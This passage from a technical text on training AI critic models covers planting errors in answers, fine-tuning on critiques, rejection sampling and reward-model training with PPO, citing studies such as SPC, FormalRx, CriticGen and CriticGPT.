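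Rules also produce some errors much more often than others. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) plants errors in logic problems to train models that score each reasoning step. The researchers adjusted the 20,000 examples so that the errors the templates produced most often, such as confusing "and" with "or", wouldn't dominate. They kept rarer errors, such as circular references and missing prerequisites, so that the data would also include reasoning that fails as a whole.

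Another option is to ask a model for a wrong but plausible answer, or to have it add a mistake to a correct one. In early experiments for *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), however, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake, or made one that no solver would plausibly make. When Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct plant errors in maths solutions, most were arithmetic slips or confused variables. In one solution the model got a basic property of absolute values wrong, and in another it used the wrong price range.

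More careful prompts can produce much harder errors. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write faulty proofs for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used five kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Starting material |
|---|---|
| Make one small change that breaks the proof | A correct proof |
| Add comments that defend the faulty reasoning | A wrong proof by another model |
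| Answer with Python code where the task requires a Lean proof | The problem in ordinary language |
| Make a mistake that models often make | The formal statement |
| Write a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails | The formal statement |

Except for the Python answers, each faulty proof had to parse as Lean code but fail the proof checker. The researchers also discarded trivial failures, identified by error messages such as "unexpected token". They then had models score a correct proof and a faulty one separately. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5 itself, scored the correct proof higher 70.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random scoring. Models specialised for theorem proving did much worse.

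These 250 pairs are a test set, but the prompts could also produce training data. Only the first prompt offers all the benefits of planting, because it starts from a correct proof and makes one change. When a model writes a wrong proof from scratch, there is no correct original, so someone still has to work out how to fix it. The second prompt takes a natural error and adds only the disguise. It could be useful for training a critic that tends to believe confident explanations.

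### Working from a list of error types

If a model keeps planting the same few errors, the developer can give it a list of errors to plant. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for translations of mathematical statements into Lean. A translation can pass all of Lean's automatic checks and still mean something different from the original. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may therefore become false or trivial without any warning.

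The team read about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some change the mathematical content, for example with a wrong quantifier or exponent. Others misstate the conditions under which a statement holds, and a few come from the way Lean calculates. When an error fits more than one type, it gets the label that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority. The team tested the list by checking whether a model could produce an error of every type and whether each error matched its label.

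They started with 17,825 correct translations. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the error types that could apply, wrote a faulty version for each, and recorded the type, the location and an explanation. The data then went through two filters:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Correct translations to start from | 17,825 |
| Faulty versions written | about 70,000 |
| Accepted by Lean | 56,673 |
| Kept after a second check of the label | 52,521 |

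Wang and colleagues used the first filter, which has a different purpose from the one in *FormalRewardBench*, to keep only errors that Lean can't detect. A critic doesn't need to learn from translations that Lean already rejects. For the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4 compared each faulty version with the original and classified the error again. Having the original makes this far easier than ordinary criticism. In a manual check of 200 examples, 98% had correct labels.

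That accuracy is hard to match with natural errors. Zheng, Lou and colleagues checked their critiques of natural wrong answers for *Critic-CoT* and found that about one in seven picked the wrong step or gave the wrong reason. But a list of error types can contain only those its makers have seen, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare or new kinds may not fit theirs. Including a type in the data also doesn't show how often policies make that error.

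### A generator trained against the critic

OpenAI's contractors tried to write errors that a critic would miss, and *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do the same. This "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step of a maths solution as an incorrect one. A critic then reads the solution up to and including that step and judges whether the step is correct. Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

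The generator first learned from real mistakes. In PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of maths solutions with human labels for each step, some partial solutions have both a right and a wrong next step. GPT-4 wrote out how to get from the right step to the wrong one, starting from one of five error types, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the result. They trained the first version of the critic on about 21,800 critiques of PRM800K steps, keeping only critiques whose verdict matched the human label.

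In each round of the game, the generator alters a randomly chosen step. To check whether the new step is wrong, the solver that wrote the solution tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The critic then judges the step. If it catches the error, it receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives −1; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The generator also loses if the altered step doesn't qualify as an error. The critic's training data includes correct steps for balance.

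The solver test needs no human or second judge, but it doesn't directly check the mathematics. A true but unhelpful step could lead the solver into a dead end and count as an error. A false step will usually fail the test if the solver sometimes recovers from it, so the critic trains on few errors that leave the final answer correct. The test is still essential to training the generator. When Chen and colleagues left failed attempts out of the generator's training data, the share of its altered steps that passed the test fell to 12.1%. With those attempts included, the share rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds.

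On steps from ProcessBench, half of them correct and half wrong, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The errors in these steps are natural and were labelled by people, so training on planted errors did carry over to natural ones. On DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%), though it caught fewer of the wrong ones (52.8%, down from 64.0%).

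The two models also have to be evenly matched. After the first round, the generator beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got better results when they paired the improved generator with the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, and then retrained that critic on the data from both rounds.

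*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) builds this balance into the reward for an agent that plants bugs in software. The reward depends on how often a second agent fixes the bug, with a penalty if the second agent always or never succeeds. The second agent learns to repair code, but the same rule would suit training a critic.

### Do critics trained on planted errors catch natural ones?

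OpenAI's results suggest that planting errors is well worth the effort. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, and these critics did far worse on both planted bugs and natural bugs that contractors had caught earlier. The team published no figures for this comparison. GPT-4 graded the critiques, using the questions that contractors had answered in the main experiments. The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because raters agreed less when there was no known bug.

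Tang and colleagues got the opposite result for SCRIT. In their comparison of training data, the version trained on planted errors came last:

| Training data | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% |
| Planted errors | 49.0% |
| Natural errors, critiques written without a reference solution | 55.1% |
| Natural errors, critiques written with a reference solution | 58.3% |

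Training on planted errors made the model worse than no training at all, and more of the data made it worse still.

These two results conflict less than they seem to, because in both experiments the better critic learned from data with a dependable account of what was wrong. At OpenAI, the planted bugs came with a reliable description and the natural ones didn't. In SCRIT, the best critiques of natural errors came from a model that could see a correct solution. After planting an error, the model criticised the altered solution without that help and made little use of the information it had about the error. Neither experiment compares planted and natural errors with equally good descriptions. The fairest comparison in SCRIT is between the two versions without a reference solution, where training on natural errors still scored about 6 points higher.

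The table-reading critic allows a cleaner comparison of natural and planted errors. Yang and colleagues trained one version on errors that Qwen3-8B had made naturally and another on errors planted using their four rules. They tested both on 3,600 pieces of text from three models and three sets of questions. The version trained on natural errors had an average F1 score of 78.2, compared with 69.5 for the untrained model, and did better than the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and question set. The version trained on planted errors improved most on the model or the question set that had supplied its training data. It did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout.

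Both versions learned from one model's answers to one set of questions, so narrow training data can't fully explain the difference. The natural version had an advantage because Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled both its training data and the test data, the latter with access to the correct answers. But three annotators checked 100 of the test labels and judged about 93% of them correct, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

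Yang and colleagues suspect that the critic learned quirks of the planted data. One possible quirk is that the rest of the answer doesn't follow from the planted error. In one natural example, a model mistakes the Soviet Union's seven gold medals for silver, so it concludes that the Soviet Union won the most silver medals. Sweden actually did, with four. But if a program swaps a value in a finished answer, the later reasoning may still depend on the old value, and a critic can learn to look for the mismatch. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in SPC by cutting off the solution at the planted step.

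FormalRx helped with natural errors too, but less than its main scores suggest. On planted errors, the model's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.88 after training, up from 0.83 before. About three-quarters of the test translations were faulty, so a critic that called every translation faulty would have scored about 0.86. On a collection of natural errors, the model scored 0.596 after training and 0.565 before. These scores are lower partly because only about a third of the translations in that collection are faulty.

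Plain accuracy makes the comparison easier to read:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| Natural errors, ConsistencyCheck | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Natural errors, EPLA | 68.1% | 69.6% |

So the model gained between a sixth and just over a third as much on natural errors as on planted ones. These tests cover only the verdict. The model also became much better at naming, locating and correcting planted errors, but Wang and colleagues had no natural examples with the labels needed to test whether those skills improved on natural errors too.

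CriticGPT shows a similar bias. Compared with ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT without an added search step did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Even so, it was more accurate and more thorough on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. OpenAI's natural test set was also biased, because it contained only bugs that somebody had already noticed. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find.

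### An experiment on self-correction

Wu and colleagues ran the most discouraging experiment, although it trains a different skill from critiquing a finished answer. They wanted models to notice and correct their own mistakes while still working on a problem. They used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

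To make the planted multiplication errors match real ones, the researchers studied the mistakes that models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote rules to produce them. When they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 real mistakes, the exact mistake appeared among them in at least 95% of cases.

The models learned to recognise planted errors but missed many natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the mistake.

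Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. A policy makes a natural mistake because it assigns the wrong step a high probability at that point in that problem. A program that plants the same mistake at random will mostly put it where the policy wouldn't have made it. The step then looks out of place, and a critic trained on it can learn to react to that. This should matter most for a critic that shares the policy's weaknesses, such as one trained from the same model. A critic built on a different model may assign the policy's mistakes a low probability even when the policy doesn't.

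### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who planted the errors, how subtle they were and how the developers used the labels.

| Experiment | Who planted the errors | Selected to fool a critic | Use of the labels | Effect on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors | Yes | Helping people rank critiques | Large gain over unmodified code alone |
| Chen and colleagues | A trained model | Yes | Rewarding correct verdicts | Clear gain |
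| Wang and colleagues | A model with a list | No | Examples to imitate | Small gain |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules | No | Examples, then rewards for verdicts | Gains close to the training data, losses further away |
| Tang and colleagues | A prompted model | No | Examples to imitate | Loss |
| Wu and colleagues | Rules | No | Examples to imitate | Large drop in recognition compared with planted errors |

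Whether people or models planted the errors explains little by itself. Models planted them in both SPC and SCRIT, but this worked only in SPC. McAleese and colleagues hoped that models would plant errors closer to the ones they naturally make, but SCRIT suggests that a model won't do so just because it is asked. No experiment here has people and models plant errors in the same answers, so it isn't clear whether paying contractors to plant them is worth the cost.

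Subtlety fits the results better. The two clearest successes both selected errors that a current critic sometimes missed. SPC's failed second round also supports this explanation, since the critic got worse when it trained on errors it nearly always caught. Chen and colleagues fixed the problem by changing both the critic's starting point and its opponent, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtlety. The self-correction experiment shows that copying the form of real errors isn't enough. Selecting errors against a current critic may help because it tests each error in context and removes many that look out of place.

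How the labels are used also seems to matter. All three experiments that trained models only by imitation had small gains or worse. Imitation teaches a critic to write what somebody wrote about a planted error, including any sign that the error was easy to find. OpenAI used the planted bug mainly to help people decide which of several critiques was best, and SPC used the planted error to check whether the critic's verdict was right. But rewards don't make up for planted errors that are too easy or too artificial. Yang and colleagues also rewarded correct verdicts, after a first stage of imitation, and the version they trained on planted errors still did badly away from its training data.

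Both successful critics also had some natural data. OpenAI included unmodified code, and Chen and colleagues began with human-labelled steps before they planted any errors. The natural data may be as important as the selection of subtle errors, but none of these experiments separates their effects.

Natural errors are the better main source when a developer has an answer key or good tests, and planted ones can fill gaps, such as questions the policy rarely gets wrong. Planting is most useful for open-ended work, where nobody can reliably tell what is wrong with an ordinary answer. There it makes sense to choose planted errors that the current critic misses, keep some natural answers in the training data, and hold back a set of natural errors for testing. If the critic's score rises on planted errors but not on the natural test set, more planted errors of the same kind are unlikely to help.

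In software, developers can combine the advantages of planted and natural errors. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to existing programs, then trained code-repair models on the bugs the agents introduced by accident. These models did 2% better than models trained on deliberately planted bugs, with half as many training examples. *Self-Play SWE-RL* takes bugs from its repair agent's failed attempts to fix planted ones. In both cases, the bugs come from a model that was trying to write correct code, and the developer still has an earlier version of the code for comparison.

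## Supervised fine-tuning on critiques

Once a developer has flawed answers and true descriptions of the flaws, the simplest way to train a critic is to have it reproduce the descriptions. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model reads the question $x$ and the answer $y$, and training raises the probability it gives to the critique $c$, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$L_{\text{critique}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log \pi_\phi(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})\right].$$

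Here $c_{<t}$ is the part of the critique before token $t$. The sum includes only the critique's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the flawed answer.

In CTRL, the input also contains an instruction to give constructive feedback without supplying a solution. The target has an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict, each under a fixed heading. The verdict comes last, so the model can base it on the analysis it has just written. Xie and colleagues made a single pass through at most 18,820 examples in batches of 256, or about 74 updates.

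### Who writes the critiques

Developers often get the critiques from a stronger model. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) used critiques from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters to train Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion. *Generative Verifiers* used Gemini 1.0 Pro's critiques of grade-school solutions to train much smaller Gemma models. The trained Gemma models judged solutions better than a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro. One likely reason is that Gemini was given a correct solution when it wrote the training critiques.

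Training on varied critiques also helps. Zhang and colleagues got better verifiers by training on several critiques of each solution instead of one, and suspect that this kept the model from learning the errors in any single critique. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), training on critiques pooled from several models worked better than training on critiques from one model. Gains levelled off after about 12,000 examples.

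The developer of a leading model may have no stronger teacher. The model can write its own training critiques, but then something has to choose among them. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own critiques, the average direction of the first update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c \mid x, y)\right] = \nabla_\phi \sum_c \pi_\phi(c \mid x, y) = 0,$$

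because the probabilities always add up to 1. Anything useful the model learns has to come from the filter.

Critic-RM, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses human preferences to filter its training data. Each example pairs an answer people preferred with one they didn't or, for maths, a right answer with a wrong one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The pair stays in the data only if the preferred or correct answer has the higher average score. The model then either merges the ten critiques into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two.

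The model produces both a critique and a score, so training minimises two losses. Critiques take longer to learn, while scoring overfits after more than one pass over the data. Yu and colleagues therefore trained on critiques alone in the first pass, then gradually reduced the weight on the critique loss from 1 to 0.1 in the second while increasing the weight on the scoring loss.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, Critic-RM reached 90.5%. A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs reached 86.4%, and a version of Ankner and colleagues' method reached 87.6%. Critic-RM also filtered and refined its critiques, and leaving out the filter lowered its accuracy, so the comparison doesn't prove that a model's own critiques are better than a teacher's. The method still depends on people to say which answer is better, and it discards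 pairs where the model disagrees with them, which probably include many of the hardest.

### What else to include

A developer also has to decide whether the critic should learn to write corrections. Xie and colleagues left that job to the policy. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues trained one model to critique and correct, with separate examples for correction. The input for each correction example is the question, the failed solution and the critique of the faulty step, and the target is a new solution from that step onwards. Training the critic to correct makes sense when the same model will make the corrections. If the policy is stronger than the critic, a wrong correction could do more harm than a vague hint.

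The training data can also include ordinary problem solving. Zhang and colleagues added correct solutions $y^+$ to the mix, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{critique}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y^+ \mid x)\right].$$

Training verifiers on solutions as well improved verification on every task tested, whether the verifier wrote out its reasoning or answered only "Yes" or "No", but too much solution data made verification worse. Models trained on both critiques and solutions also solved more problems than models trained on solutions alone.

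### Rejection sampling

Some critiques in any large collection will be wrong, whoever wrote them. Rejection sampling is the standard remedy:

1. Sample a critique of an answer.
2. Keep it if its verdict is right or, under a stricter rule, if it leads to a successful repair. Otherwise sample another, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. Fine-tune the critic on the critiques that passed.
4. Use the new critic to write the next round of critiques.

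A critic trained this way learns to write on its first try the kind of critique its teacher needed several tries to produce, so Zheng, Lou and colleagues argue that it can become better than its teacher. But some of the critiques it trains on will have passed the filter by luck, and it learns nothing from the rejected ones about what to avoid.

*Critic-CoT* trains its final critic by fine-tuning the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct on critiques from both GPT-4 Turbo and the first critic. Starting from the original model prevents the final critic from directly inheriting the first critic's tendencies, although some will remain in the critiques it learns from.

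### Better verdicts, but few extra repairs

CTRL shows that fine-tuning can improve a critic's verdicts without helping the policy. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the critic's average F1 rose from 61.19 to 68.55. But the policy's solve rate after revision stayed at 8.36%, because 3.03% of all its programs went from working to broken, cancelling out the extra repairs.

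The two F1 scores behind the average suggest an explanation. The paper reports that the fine-tuned critic scored 95.54 on working programs and 41.26 on failing ones. But most of the policy's programs fail, and with that mix, the scores are arithmetically possible only if the labels are swapped. If they are, the critic was still bad at recognising working code after fine-tuning. Its training critiques had also advised starting over whenever a program failed every test, so a wrong verdict may have led the policy to discard a working program.

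In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in mathematics. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write critiques and removed those that had the wrong verdict, ignored the instructions or gave away the solution. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the remaining 10,000 or so. Each then criticised its starting model's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition.

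The table compares these results with those for Critic-RM, whose critiques went to a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Critic | Verdicts, before and after fine-tuning | Correct after repair, with untrained and fine-tuned critic |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, first stage | 61.2 → 68.6 (F1) | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| RefCritic, from Qwen2.5-14B | 51.8% → 80.6% | 14.5% → 15.0% |
| RefCritic, from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.5% → 78.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
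| Critic-RM, with summaries | 80.8 → 88.3 (F1) | 67.0% → 74.3% |

The jump from 51.8% to 80.6% is weaker evidence of improvement than its size suggests. Qwen2.5-14B solves only 14.4% of these problems, so if the test answers were typical of it, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%. The smaller gain in the third row is more convincing because that policy is right about half the time. The small drop in repairs in that row means little, since the fine-tuned critic is slightly ahead in a second set of results in the same paper, 51.3% to 50.0%.

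Critic-RM is the exception, with large gains in both columns. Its critic was almost nine times the size of the policy, whereas the critics in the other rows came from the same model as the policy. A small policy may be able to fix many of its mistakes once a larger model reliably points them out. When the critic and policy come from the same model, they are more likely to lack the same knowledge.

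On harder problems, the *Critic-CoT* model also gained more from judging answers than from repairing them. Repeated critique and repair raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems only from 57.6% to 57.8%. A majority vote over 512 answers scored 65.4% on the same problems, and 68.4% when the model first removed the answers it judged wrong. Repair helped more on grade-school problems, raising accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%.

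### Why imitation falls short

The loss gives every token the same weight, although a few matter far more than the rest. In a 400-token critique with a one-token verdict, giving the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99 adds 0.68 to the loss. Raising the probability of each of the 400 tokens from 0.60 to 0.61, perhaps by matching the writer's style a little better, reduces the loss by 6.6. So a model can reduce the loss a lot by learning how critiques usually sound.

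Verdicts still improve because the training signal for them is clear. A verdict always appears in the same place, has only two possible values, and is nearly always labeled correctly. The diagnosis is different in every critique, and the loss gives no extra weight to the words that identify the flaw. If the correct critique places the flaw in step 4, a fluent critique that places it in step 3 may be almost identical word for word.

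Tang, Xiang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned critics often reached correct verdicts through shallow or faulty reasoning. When the critics did locate an error, they tended to give vague advice or restate the problem's requirements. Some of these habits may have come from the training data, because the filter had checked the critiques' verdicts but not the reasoning behind them.

A further problem with critiques written by a teacher model is that the critic learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own. Suppose it is checking the solution about Tim's cable bill and wrongly approves the line that prices the two bundled services at 8 dollars. A good teacher rarely makes that mistake, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from it. The critic will probably continue as the teacher does after a correct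 approval, and approve the rest of the solution.

Ankner and colleagues measured one effect of this mismatch. Their model writes a critique, and an added output layer then uses the question, answer and critique to produce a score. In use, that layer always receives the model's own critiques. When they trained it on the teacher's critiques instead, the answers it picked from sets of 16 won less often against a stronger model's answers. The win rate fell by 3.31 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.56 for the larger one. To avoid this, they first fine-tuned the model on the teacher's critiques, then had it replace all of them with its own before training the scoring layer. The experiment shows that the mismatch makes the scoring worse, but doesn't measure how much it harms the model's critique writing.

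### CriticGen, a system without reinforcement learning

Many developers use fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) deliberately use only fine-tuning in *CriticGen*. They object that most evaluators can improve answers only through a further stage of optimisation or selection. They wanted to test whether a model could learn the whole process, from judging an answer to rewriting it, by imitating complete examples. Leaving out a reward stage also makes it clear that any gains come from the examples.

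CriticGen consists of two fine-tuned models. The first reads a question and an answer and writes a list of about eight criteria for that particular answer, each with a scale from 0 to 5. The second takes one criterion at a time and produces a score, a reason, a specific suggestion and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples for both. For the second model, Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently gave the same score as GPT-5. That left about 1.18 million training examples, around a hundred times as many as *RefCritic* used.

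Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B in this way raised the correlation between its scores and the reference scores from 0.64 to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5. The reference scores are GPT-5's own, limited to cases where two other models agreed, and Qwen2.5-7B had trained on more than a million of them. Its higher correlation therefore doesn't mean it is a better judge than GPT-5.

Training improved the rewritten answers much less. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B made 69.5% of answers better and 10.8% worse, while CriticGen made 73.2% better and 6.7% worse. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters improved slightly more answers, 73.8%. GPT-5 again judged the results, one criterion at a time, so a rewrite counted as better may be worse in some other way.

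The most useful result for someone designing training examples comes from leaving parts out:

| What the second model learned to write | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and new answer | 73.5% |
| The same without the reason | 60.5% |
| The same without the suggestion | 61.6% |
| Only the new answer | 62.4% |

The model did better than when it rewrote the answer directly only with both the reason and the suggestion. But the scores hardly changed when the reasons were missing. CriticGen writes its score first, so the score can't be based on the reasoning that follows. In "Generative Verifiers", by contrast, most of the gain came from writing the reasoning before the verdict.

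Du and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit GPT-5's blind spots. They suggest using reinforcement learning next to tie the feedback more closely to actual improvement.

### Learning to solve problems by criticising answers

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, use the same loss to train better problem solvers. Their models learn to criticise answers, but afterwards they simply answer questions. The training set has 50,000 questions, mostly about mathematics and science, with existing answers of mixed quality and critiques by GPT-4o. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base models on 50,000 answers, using either the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had approved or answers that it had written. These are the average scores on six maths benchmarks:

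| Base model | Before training | Best result from answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The method worked even though about 20% of 50 sampled critiques contained mistakes. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 52.0. Adding 50,000 good solutions to the critiques lowered its score from 57.1 to 54.8. Zhang and colleagues found that solutions help, but they measured how well the model verified answers, so the two findings don't conflict.

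These models became better at solving problems but were not dependable critics. When Wang, Yue and Chen had them criticise and revise their own answers, the models did worse than when they answered directly, because they missed errors and rejected correct solutions. Training on critiques doesn't always improve problem solving, either. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), which trains critics for questions about images, imitating another model's critiques substantially reduced the model's ability to answer such questions. *Critique-Coder*, by Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, applies critique training to programming, but replaces imitation with a reward given only for reaching the right verdict.

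## Training against a reward model with PPO

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and training makes the good ones more probable, which requires a way to score them. A program can provide the score if it can run the code or compare final answers, but no program can do this for a script without tests, a legal contract or the argument of a research paper. In these cases, developers ask people to compare critiques, then train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and CriticGPT is the best-known critic trained this way.

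### From comparisons to a score

A rater compares two critiques of the interval-merging function with the planted bug. The first points out that an interval lying inside the previous one shortens the result, and the second criticizes vague variable names. The rater prefers the first. The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer. It takes the question $x$, the answer $y$ and a critique $c$, and produces one number, $R_\psi(x, y, c)$. Training should make this number higher for the first critique than for the second.

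The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{R}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores. For a preferred critique $c_w$ and a rejected one $c_l$,

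$$P(c_w \succ c_l) = \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y,c_w) - R_\psi(x,y,c_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises

$$L(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y,c_w) - R_\psi(x,y,c_l)\big)\right].$$

With made-up scores for the two critiques, the loss behaves like this:

| Score of the critique that finds the bug | Score of the complaint about names | Predicted chance that the rater prefers the first | Loss |
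|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% | 1.17 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 3.2 | 0.4 | 94% | 0.06 |

Only the difference between two critiques' scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other critiques of the same answer. The reward model can rank four bad critiques, but its scores won't show that all four are bad.

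A rater who ranks $K$ critiques produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four critiques gives six pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI found that shuffling such pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, because each output appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step solved the problem.

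### The PPO objective

The critic now writes critiques, and training maximises

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; c\sim\pi_\phi}\left[R_\psi(x,y,c) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(c \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x,y)}\right].$$

- $D$ is the collection of questions and answers to criticise.
- $\pi_\phi$ is the critic in training, and $c$ is a critique it has just written.
- $R_\psi$ is the reward model, which stays fixed during the run.
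- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that the critic started from.
- $\beta$ sets how much the critic pays for drifting away from that copy.

The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the critic writes a 200-token critique, and each token is 10% more probable than under the starting model. The log ratio is 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.38, nearly half of the 0.8-point lead in the second row of the table.

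*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one way of writing, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

PPO's own contribution is a way to improve the critic in small steps. The reward arrives only when the critique is finished, so a value network reads the critique so far and estimates the reward still to come. Comparing what happened with this estimate gives each token $c_t$ an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected. PPO then maximises

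$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(c_t \mid x,y,c_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c_t \mid x,y,c_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the critic that wrote the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the critic gains nothing from making a good token more than 20% more probable than it was when the batch was written. The clipping slows each update, while the KL penalty limits the total drift.

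When OpenAI trained a summarization model with PPO, it started the value network as a copy of the reward model and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because with shared parameters, early updates damaged what the policy had already learned. Training a critique model this way requires four networks: the critique model, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the value network. The value network can also cause problems, and Xie and colleagues found PPO unstable when they rewarded critiques based on test results.

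### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

After planting a bug, each contractor rated three model-written critiques and their own from 1 to 7 on six questions:

1. Does the critique point out the planted bug?
2. Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
3. Does it contain a nitpick?
4. Does it contain a fake problem?
5. How concise is it?
6. How good is it overall, relative to the others?

Only the last answer, the overall rating, trained the reward model. The instructions told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, so those qualities should influence the rating, but each contractor decided how to weigh a missed bug against an invented one. McAleese and colleagues relied on comparisons because people rate critiques more consistently when they see them side by side.

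Contractors also agreed more often when they knew which bug to look for. This matters a lot for the reward model because the scores it learns depend on how consistently raters choose. Suppose, as a simplification, that each rater independently picks the better of two critiques with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the score difference that best fits their choices is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

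| Chance that a rater picks the better critique | Agreement between two raters | Best-fitting score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 |

With unreliable raters, the reward for finding the bug shrinks to 0.41, and a critique could gain that much just by sounding more professional. For comparison, the labelers who ranked InstructGPT's outputs agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 84%.

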